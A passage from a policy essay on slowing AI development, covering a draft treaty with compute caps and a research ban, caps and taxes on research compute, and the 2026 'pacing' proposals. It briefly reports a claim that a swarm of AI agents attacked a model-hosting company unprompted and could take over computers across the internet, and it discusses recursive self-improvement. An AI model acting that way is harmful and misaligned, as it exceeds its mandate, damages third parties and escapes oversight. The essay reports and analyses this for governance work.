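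The upper limit is about a twentieth of the training compute estimated for GPT-4 and a five-hundredth of that estimated for Grok 4. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale without an exemption, which the coalition could grant for work such as safety evaluations or medical technology. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rules by accident. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and deliberately set them low to allow for better methods.

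The research ban covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training across scattered sites and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips, because these would make projects easier to hide. A more efficient chip, for instance, uses less electricity for the same work. Scientists could still develop AI for specific purposes such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as the work didn't advance general abilities. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

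A Research Controls division within the coalition would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. It would also answer researchers' questions and revise these categories as the field changed. The coalition's director-general could revise them immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Researchers would depend heavily on these decisions, because the treaty prohibits methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" compute, and researchers can't always predict which methods will.

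For monitored training runs, the coalition would instead keep a list of permitted methods and forbid everything else. Such a list is easier to enforce. Inspectors would read the training code before the run and could stop the run if they found a method that wasn't on the list. An unlisted method would also be evidence of banned research. The treaty counts selecting and generating training data as methods, but not prompting or other techniques that don't change the model itself. The list would therefore cover improvements in data, which may account for much of the measured progress.

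#### Policing, stages and length

Each country would set up an agency to keep in contact with researchers in related fields and punish violations. The United States and China could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and report a common belief that only hundreds are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The agencies would have to watch many more people if a newcomer could make an important discovery.

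The treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. If the coalition's executive council called for an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. A serious weakness is that the council must agree unanimously and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services. If a country persisted in breaking the rules, others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its AI facilities.

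Scher and colleagues describe one possible route to the treaty in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips and AI research.
2. They exchange confidential reports on powerful systems and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full treaty takes effect, including the research ban.
5. Countries use the time for alignment research and for problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
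6. They build superintelligence safely.

The stages have no dates. If the first three took several years, researchers could keep improving their methods during that time, and governments would have to enforce the eventual limits on training that had by then become more efficient.

The treaty would have no end date, and its drafters think the halt might last decades. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, among other conditions. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The drafters concede the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

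### How much time a research ban could gain

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, compares a halt in research with a halt in compute. Suppose compute grows 5x a year, efficiency grows 3x, and a government stops one of them for six months while the other continues. When the halt ends, growth resumes at the old rate without making up the lost ground. The delay is then

delay = 6 months × log(yearly growth of what stopped) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

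The calculation gives about 2.4 months without new research (6 × log 3 / log 15) and about 3.6 months without added compute (6 × log 5 / log 15). A research halt gains more time if efficiency grows faster than compute.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Delay from six months without new research | Delay from six months without added compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 6x | 3.2 months | 2.8 months |
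| 10x | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |

The calculation assumes that compute and methods improve independently and that nothing accumulates during the halt. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a halt in compute would probably also slow research and gain more time than the table shows. People could also save up ideas during a research halt or build data centres during a compute halt. Ideas are probably easier to accumulate in secret than data centres, since a researcher can keep them in a notebook.

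The table also assumes perfect enforcement, which is much less realistic for research than for chips. If efficiency normally grew 6x a year and a ban reduced this only to 2.4x, the six-month halt would gain 1.6 months instead of 3.2. To gain as much as a perfectly enforced halt in compute, the ban would have to reduce efficiency growth from 6x to 1.2x a year. If efficiency normally grew 10x a year, reducing it to 2x would be enough, but if it normally grew 3x, even a perfectly enforced research ban would gain less than a halt in compute.

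A government that could enforce only one restriction should therefore usually choose compute. To stop progress altogether, governments would also have to restrict research on algorithms. If they restricted only compute, progress would continue, at just over half its previous speed if methods improved 6x a year.

### Ways to restrict research

Governments could try to ban specific lines of research. Barnett and colleagues give this a medium grade for technical readiness, because someone would still have to work out which lines to ban. If governments banned one named technique, such as training across many sites, researchers would know clearly what to avoid, but they might find another that did the same job. A broader ban would be harder to get around but would stop more harmless work.

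Recent bills mostly target the systems that research might produce. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills against superintelligence in the United States and the United Kingdom. Sanders and Casar introduced the American bill in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes prison sentences of up to 20 years and defines superintelligence to include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and that the Senate and House versions were both still in committee in November.

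With better methods, a developer could stay below this threshold and train a system that the pause was meant to stop. The ban on superintelligence would still apply if the system met the definition, but officials would first have to find it and test what it could do.

#### Publication, model weights and secrecy

Governments could start with existing law to limit publication. Scher and colleagues point to US export rules, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export and requires a licence, even inside the country. They suggest that governments begin by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Because these limits would slow followers more than leaders, they would help mainly by making a compute cap last longer.

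Limits on releasing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would work in a similar way. Barnett and colleagues give these limits a high grade, but they would come too late for many capable models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The draft treaty therefore limits further training of existing models instead of trying to recall them. Engineers might one day build models that run only on approved hardware or resist further training, but Barnett and colleagues give both ideas a low grade.

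Companies could also guard their weights and research secrets better, which Barnett and colleagues rate as medium. Better security would keep discoveries away from smugglers and rival states without slowing the company that made them. But secrecy could hinder an agreement, because international inspectors might need to know how a developer trained a new system to judge whether it was safe. Carlsmith expects that countries would fear leaks to their rivals' secret projects, and that this fear could significantly hamper cooperation.

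#### Research by AI systems

Tracking human researchers will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers forbid their models from doing this research in the model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. They give the idea a high grade, but a developer could remove the rule from its own model, and someone who obtained the weights might be able to train the model to ignore it.

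Some politicians want to make such rules compulsory. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that Congressman Ro Khanna plans a bill, with criminal penalties, to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Casar says his bill with Sanders would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Lawmakers would have to decide how much human involvement makes the work legal, since a researcher might design an experiment and leave an AI system to write the code, run the experiment and suggest the next one.

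Enforcement would be difficult too. Scher and colleagues think it would be much easier for inspectors to check that nobody is training a new model than that an existing model isn't doing forbidden research. They therefore want a halt before AI systems can contribute much to AI research.

### Whether governments could enforce a ban

A ban on algorithms research would be harder to enforce than a cap on chips, because the research doesn't need a factory that a satellite can photograph. Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic about enforcement within one country. He argues that a government that outlaws an activity and seriously tries to stop it can usually deter most people. Researchers also still rely on large amounts of compute for experiments, which officials can monitor. He admits that the rewards for illegal AI research would be greater than for other kinds of banned research.

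Large companies would find a ban especially hard to evade, because hundreds of employees would know about the work and any of them could report it. Small groups could evade it more easily, and Scher and colleagues concede that a project on an alternative to deep learning might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A ban would therefore be most effective against the steady progress of large companies and least effective against surprise discoveries, which are one reason Scher and colleagues want a ban.

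Enforcement between rival states is harder still. Carlsmith writes that the United States might become confident that China wasn't building new data centres, but could hardly be as confident that no secret team was working on algorithms with chips that had escaped monitoring. Even if both governments wanted everyone to stop, each might continue in secret because it expected the other to. He worries that this suspicion could undermine agreements that cover only compute.

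The treaty's interviews, whistleblowers and auditors are meant to reduce this suspicion. Scher and colleagues argue that people working on a secret project might have good reason to report it, because they might fear superintelligence themselves. That is plausible for some projects, but a government could choose loyal researchers and keep them from travelling. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could verify compliance, but deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should ban. Inspectors would need to know which research was banned before they could judge whether anyone had broken the rules.

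Closer surveillance would make secret research harder, but it would also reduce people's liberty. Carlsmith thinks that enough surveillance to be highly confident that no one was doing illegal research would be "extremely scary", much more so than monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues say they want to use non-invasive methods, but their list includes interviews by foreign officials and monitoring of researchers' employment. Their better reply is that if research continues, governments might eventually have to choose between monitoring home computers and giving up on limits. This argument favours a research ban only if the ban would work without equally intrusive surveillance.

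#### The overlap with safety research

A research ban could also stop some of the safety research that the delay is meant to allow time for. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and a study of how a model reasons may show developers how to improve its reasoning. A ban on everything that might increase capabilities would therefore cover some alignment research, but exempting anything described as safety research would give companies an easy way around the ban.

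The draft treaty deals with this partly through its category of controlled research, which scientists could continue under monitoring. The coalition could also allow larger training runs for safety evaluations, and researchers could go on studying existing models. These exceptions would protect a lot of useful work, but researchers would need permission to test a new training method at scale, even if its purpose was to make models safer.

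Carlsmith considers alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, the main purpose of a pause, so a strict ban on algorithm research could prevent the work the pause is meant to allow. Stopping that work would be a smaller loss to someone who thinks that current methods can't produce safe superintelligence, or that the research itself is too dangerous.

### What the precedents show

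Carlsmith mentions in passing that governments already outlaw various kinds of research on chemical and biological weapons, along with gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. He doesn't examine how well these bans have worked. They show that a government can treat some knowledge as too dangerous to pursue, but they are weaker evidence that it could stop research that earns large companies money.

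A closer legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. Scher and colleagues cite this rule as a model for restricting AI research, but it may violate the right to free speech. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the restriction was constitutional. A ban on publishing AI research would probably raise the same question.

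The history of cryptography is less encouraging. Until 1996 the United States controlled cryptographic techniques as weapons, and over the decades it issued hundreds of secrecy orders on related patents. Scher and colleagues cite these rules as evidence that governments can control technical knowledge, while Sastry and colleagues cite cryptography as a failure because the government couldn't stop RSA from spreading. Both are right about the history, since the government had the legal power to restrict the research but still lost control of an important algorithm. AI methods resemble cryptography more than nuclear weapons because they are just as easy to copy and don't require rare materials to use.

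Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists drew up voluntary guidelines that ruled out especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. But they gave up only a few experiments, whereas AI companies would have to stop the work that does most to improve their products. Paying researchers to do something else might help. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects so that they would be less likely to help other countries build weapons.

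The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 is the clearest warning. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for many years across many facilities. Carlsmith blames the lack of effective verification. The draft AI treaty would have much stronger verification, at least for chips. But algorithmic research could be easier to hide than the Soviet programme was, because a small team may not need special facilities.

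Scher and colleagues write that these precedents show governments can put such measures in place, not that the measures will work. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher similarly says that governments have previously done the things in the treaty only "to some extent".

The record of states giving up weapons may still be better than it seems, because people more easily remember the weapons that were built. States abandoned most of the roughly thirty nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. But many abandoned military projects would have taken years of spending before they produced anything useful. AI companies can sell each improvement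 as soon as they make it, so they have a much stronger reason to continue.

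## The case for limiting the compute used in AI research

Governments could slow AI research by limiting the chips that researchers need to find out whether their ideas work. Someone with a new training method usually trains one small model with it and one without, compares the two, and repeats the test at larger sizes before a company risks the method on an expensive final run. Officials could measure the compute used in these tests without reading researchers' notes or judging which lines of research are dangerous.

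Research compute includes the compute used to run experiments, generate training data, run AI systems that help with research, and carry out final training runs. It doesn't include the compute used to serve customers, so limiting research compute would hardly affect hospitals or scientists who use existing models.

### A cap, a tax and a backstop

felipecalerof proposes three limits that would work together. Each company would have a hard cap on its research compute for the year. Below the cap it would pay a tax that rose with the amount it used, starting at a level high enough to spare small firms. A separate cap would limit the compute of any single training run.

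Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year for research and spends a tenth of that on one final run, about the size of Grok 4's. A cap on single runs at that size would not affect the company, which would still have 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for everything else. If the government instead capped the company's total at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the company could keep its final run only by cutting everything else by more than half. But without a cap on single runs, it could put the whole allowance into one model with five times Grok 4's training compute. A cap on single runs would prevent this and take effect at once, whereas slower research would affect finished models only after a delay.

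A tax on research compute would discourage the least valuable research first. At a rate of 100%, a company would run only the experiments it expected to be worth at least twice the price of the compute. The government could spend the revenue on reducing risks. But companies will pay more for compute as their research becomes more productive, so a fixed tax would restrain them less each year. Under a cap, a government would be certain of the quantity of compute but not of the cost to the industry, while the reverse is true under a tax.

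felipecalerof considers tradable permits, which governments use for carbon emissions, and finds them less suitable. A ton of carbon does the same harm wherever someone emits it, but a FLOP at a leading AI company carries more risk than a FLOP at a start-up.

Officials could let the cap rise each year and adjust the rate as the evidence changed. A company could earn a larger allowance by submitting a safety case, a written argument that it could manage faster progress, which would give companies a commercial reason to do safety research. To decide when to tighten the limits, officials could track how much AI raises researchers' productivity, what share of its compute each company uses internally, and how fast benchmark scores rise. felipecalerof suggests that some limits could tighten automatically when these measures crossed a threshold, because governments decide slowly.

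The argument for metering all research, not just final runs, relies on his estimate that research uses about ten times as much compute as final runs. The only support he mentions is the estimate for one company in one year and financial disclosures from Chinese AI companies that work on a smaller scale, and he says the ratio may change. If final runs used a third as much compute as research instead of a tenth, a training cap alone would cover a much larger share of the total, and metering the rest would be harder to justify. A government could measure the ratio by requiring companies to disclose how they divide their compute, which felipecalerof recommends anyway.

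### How much compute new methods have needed

Limiting research compute slows the discovery of new methods only if finding them takes a lot of compute. Barnett tested whether it does in his 2025 study of algorithmic innovation, and his results are the best evidence that such limits might achieve little.

He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in the same families. He chose these models because they were among the best open models when they came out and their developers described the training in detail. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used to train every model in the paper, and recorded the speed of the hardware.

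| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | Hardware, as a number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | The basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the values inside a network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central calculation in Transformers | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's memory needs among many chips | Negligible | 50 |

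These are small numbers. One H100 at its theoretical peak could repeat all the experiments in the original Transformer paper in about 11 hours. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers only had to check their speed. This sometimes required many chips, but only briefly.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap. About half would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. He got about the same result for a limit of eight H100s. The draft treaty he helped write would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so an unmonitored group could have done much of this research even under that treaty. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic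 progress dramatically.

Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, because Barnett counts the Transformer and a minor adjustment as one innovation each. Barnett leaves it to later work to measure how much compute each one saved. The limit of eight H100s would have blocked ZeRO but allowed the Transformer, which probably mattered more than anything else on the list.

He also compares each innovation with the cap separately, but a company with a yearly allowance would have to divide it among all its experiments. With 10²⁴ FLOP a year, it could run a thousand projects of 10²¹ FLOP each or a single project of 10²⁴. A cap that allowed any one innovation could still greatly reduce the number a company could try.

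#### What the count leaves out

Published papers describe the experiments that worked, so Barnett's totals miss failed experiments, early exploration, and later checks that a method still helps in much larger models. The totals also miss the compute used in the earlier research that each innovation built on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep many of their methods secret, and these may have taken more compute to develop. The study also leaves out post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers teach models to follow instructions and reason. Experiments on post-training probably needed less compute in the past, but developers now use more and more compute for post-training.

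Failures, large-scale tests and other development work probably use far more compute than the original papers suggest. If research compute really is ten times the compute of final runs, a company that trained a model the size of Grok 4 would have had about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP left for other work, enough for more than seven million projects the size of FlashAttention. Companies are unlikely to waste nearly all of this compute.

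Other gaps in the study make caps look more effective than they would be. Researchers at leading companies have had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. They might also choose different problems. Barnett thinks scarcity could push them toward methods that take little compute to discover and work best in systems that take little compute to train. Such systems are the hardest for a government to monitor.

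The compute that innovations need is also growing. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, the total operations used rose 2.53x a year (95% confidence interval of 1.86x to 3.38x), and the speed of the hardware rose 2.14x a year. The computing speed that a dollar buys rose only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that use more than a negligible amount of compute will need 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett writes that caps at these levels might slow algorithmic progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

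At that growth rate, a tenfold underestimate of costs equals about two and a half years of growth. A cap that would have barely restricted the research behind Llama 3 could therefore restrict research in 2028 considerably more, particularly inside large companies.

### Why progress may still depend on scale

Barnett measured how much compute it takes to discover a method, but compute also affects how useful the method is afterwards. The Transformer took little compute to invent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the Transformer's advantage seems to grow with scale, so most of its benefit came later, when developers used it to train far larger models. A cap on compute could therefore hold back most of the gains from an invention like this, even if it failed to prevent the invention itself.

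Some methods show no benefit until models are large. felipecalerof gives the example of reasoning, which he thinks wouldn't have worked meaningfully in a model the size of GPT-2, no matter how much compute researchers spent looking for it. Researchers who could train only small models might abandon a good idea because it failed at that size.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats experimental compute as the only input to the discovery of methods. The paper measures AI progress by the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that models can complete, in terms of how long the tasks take people. It assumes that the horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and that algorithms improve as researchers run experiments. Economists often write this kind of model as

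growth rate of efficiency = constant × E^λ / A^β

where E is the compute used for experiments, A is the efficiency that researchers have reached so far, λ is how strongly extra compute speeds up discovery, and β is how quickly new discoveries get harder to make. Efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β. That requires the growth rate of efficiency to equal λ/β times the growth rate of compute. So if compute grows half as fast, efficiency eventually grows half as fast too. The same is true of the time horizon, and a horizon that used to double every six months would double every twelve.

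This greatly affects how much time a limit would gain. Suppose compute normally grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, and a government slows the growth of both research and training compute.

| Yearly growth in compute | Time to make a normal year's progress if methods improve regardless | Time if methods depend entirely on research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2.2x (half the growth rate) | 1.4 years | 2 years |
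| None | 2.5 years | Ever longer, as discoveries dry up |

The right-hand column shows the eventual pace of progress. Progress would slow to that pace gradually, because researchers could keep finding new methods for a while with the compute they had.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* calls its central assumption contestable. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find better methods that make them better researchers, so progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Barnett's evidence that many innovations needed little compute also counts against the right-hand column, while the evidence about scale counts against the middle column. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, but nobody has shown where.

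#### A single cut and a lasting limit

How a government sets the limit matters as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gave up a large share of its compute would lose less ground than people might expect. (On this basis it argues that the United States could restrict its companies without losing its whole lead over China.)

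If a company's research compute kept growing 5x a year, losing half of it would set the company back about five months, and losing nine-tenths would set it back about 17 months. A single cut, even a drastic one, therefore gains a fixed amount of time. A cap that stayed the same or rose slowly would gain more time with every year it lasted, and felipecalerof proposes a cap of this kind.

#### AI systems as researchers

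AI systems that do research could make AI progress depend less on chips. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

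A limit on research compute would also constrain automated researchers, because running them and testing their ideas both take compute. A company under a cap would have to choose between running more automated researchers and running more experiments. But better automated researchers could design better experiments, and more efficient models could do more work on the same chips. Officials would therefore have to keep lowering the cap to hold progress at the same speed.

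### The pacing proposals of 2026

Proposals to restrain AI research by AI systems now come from the companies that build them. People usually call these proposals "pacing". Both Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the policy writer Anton Leicht link the word to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the newsletter Noahpinion, the main question in the debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew what pacing would mean as policy. He warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed version if no one worked out how to enforce it.

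In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

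The Anthropic co-founder's plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

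On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also control speed by imposing a waiting period before a new model can help build the next, and by pacing frontier development more generally. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that authorities could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally if the risk to society was unacceptable.

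#### The waiting period

AI systems already help with ordinary research tasks, such as writing code to filter training data, and Amodei sees no reason to forbid this. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. It is hard to say which tasks between these extremes a law should prohibit, so he would restrict which models may do the work.

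*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. After developing a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company couldn't use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that the proposal would allow narrow exceptions for safety work.

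If a company finished such a model on 1 January under a 60-day rule, its researchers would have to keep using the previous model until 2 March. People could study the new model during that time, before it influenced its successor.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the period.

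Two analyses estimated how much these waiting periods would slow AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, published the group's own modelling.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
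|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The total delay can be longer than the wait because the rule would apply again to each new model. The delay is still short because researchers would keep working with the best model they had, which would be only slightly worse. Lifland generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, and his figures are medians of wide ranges. Both analyses depend on the same group's modelling, so they support each other less than they seem to.

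In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't gain that much time. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The agency could order a wait that long, but companies would have a stronger reason to resist or evade it.

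Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks while smaller research continued. Lifland's modelling suggests this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. If that is roughly right, postponing a single large run achieves little while other research continues, which supports felipecalerof's view that limits should cover research as a whole.

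#### Compute limits or capability conditions

Amodei considers two kinds of law for the general pacing measure. One would limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. The other would forbid them to train or deploy models above a given level of capability unless the models' safety and security had improved to match. UA.News reports that he prefers the second kind and would let a regulator set the thresholds.

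Capability conditions target dangerous systems directly and let a company move quickly if it can show that its safeguards work. A compute limit would hold back a careful company as much as a reckless one.

Deciding what counts as safe enough is difficult. Officials would need to measure a model's abilities and judge whether its safeguards were adequate, and experts disagree about both the dangers and the remedies. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He supports letting governments block models, but prefers to control speed by capping research compute. felipecalerof similarly argues that a general slowdown could be easier to agree on than a safety standard.

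Capability conditions would also take effect late if officials could test only finished models. On present evidence, a compute limit seems more practical as the main way to slow AI, because officials can count chips more reliably than they can judge safety. The two approaches can be combined, as in felipecalerof's plan, under which a company that made a convincing safety case would receive a larger research allowance.

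OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied to Amodei within hours, proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that companies would have to add safeguards before their systems crossed each threshold, and that industry-wide standards would keep competitors from undercutting cautious companies. According to UA.News, the first test would be whether people can monitor and understand what a system does.

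OpenAI would track capability partly through perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity is also a poor measure of the skills that models gain in post-training. Altman and Brockman's plan is closer to a goal than a regulation because, as UA.News notes, they didn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

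#### Moving compute to customers

Other proposals would shift compute away from research and toward ordinary use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests four options, most of which a government could try in order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Officials would then check how companies were using their chips, which is easier than proving that nobody was doing research.

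The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes shifting compute away from AI research only if that research crosses a risk threshold. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and at what point. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the risky research to other uses, such as running existing models and developing new applications. Customers might benefit at first, since more compute would be available to serve them. The approach depends on recognising dangerous research in time, and companies hold most of the relevant information.

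### How companies could evade the limits

A company under a research cap would have a strong incentive to describe research as something else. Checking whether chips were doing training or inference wouldn't be enough, because much of modern research is inference. Companies run models to generate training data, grade experiment results and write code, and an automated researcher may look much like a customer's coding assistant.

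felipecalerof would count any compute that a company controls, or buys from others, if the results benefit its research in some way. Officials would add up all the operations, including those in failed experiments. Companies already track compute closely for their own purposes, and officials could check the records by subtracting the compute that served customers from the total a company owned.

Small errors in that subtraction would matter. If a company could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in a year and customers used 70% of it, 3 × 10²⁷ would remain for research. A company that falsely classified another 5% of the total as customer use would hide 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. felipecalerof includes the cap on single runs partly because a company would find it harder to pass off one large training run as customer use. Payment records could also help, because a company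 would need real or invented customers to account for the missing compute.

#### Splitting firms

A company could split into several firms and claim a separate compute allowance for each. felipecalerof says that officials would need to prevent this or count related firms' compute together. Ownership alone wouldn't reveal every connection, because one firm could run experiments under contract for another, or a group of investors could fund several start-ups that shared their results. Officials might have to look at who used the results as well as who owned the chips, which would bring back some of the difficulty of monitoring ideas.

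The progressive tax gives companies more reason to split into smaller firms, because each would pay a lower rate. Tax authorities already deal with companies that split their profits among subsidiaries, but a company can share a training method with a partner without making a payment that authorities could trace.

#### Ideas that spread between firms

Companies that obeyed their caps would still benefit from everyone else's research. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and he thinks that share may be an overestimate because companies tend to cite their own work. If ten companies each had an allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP and published what they learned, each could draw on the results of 10²⁸ FLOP of research.

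felipecalerof therefore raises the possibility of a cap on the whole field as well as on each company. He also notes that company caps would bind only the leaders, so more followers would catch up, which would make some risks worse. A cap on the whole field would have to cover universities and small firms, or at least leave room for their work within the total. Limits on publication would also help, but they would bring back the control over research that a compute limit is meant to avoid.

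#### Getting around a waiting period

A company could also evade a waiting period in other ways. It could release a series of small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It could start using a model before declaring its training complete. It could also label capabilities research as safety research, and because the two overlap, even an honest company would find some projects hard to classify.

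Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's 14-day rule lets the company decide where safety work ends and capabilities research begins. Amodei's answer to such problems is the embedded evaluators, who could compare a company's promises with its daily practice. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that companies haven't yet given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. A regulator enforcing a cap on research compute would need much of the same information, including which experiments each team runs and which models help with them. Without that access, officials could still count a company's chips, but they would have to take its word for how much of the work was research.

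## The case for delay as a bridge to other work

The restrictions described so far might delay dangerous AI by anything from a few days to several years. Supporters of delay usually see that time as a bridge to a point where people could build AGI much more safely. As Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in Axios' *First look* (2026), a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and to solve the problems it brings. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

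1. AGI built with present knowledge would carry a large risk of catastrophe.
2. Some kinds of work, such as alignment research or better laws, would lower that risk.
3. The work takes calendar time, and more of it than developers will allow on their current course.
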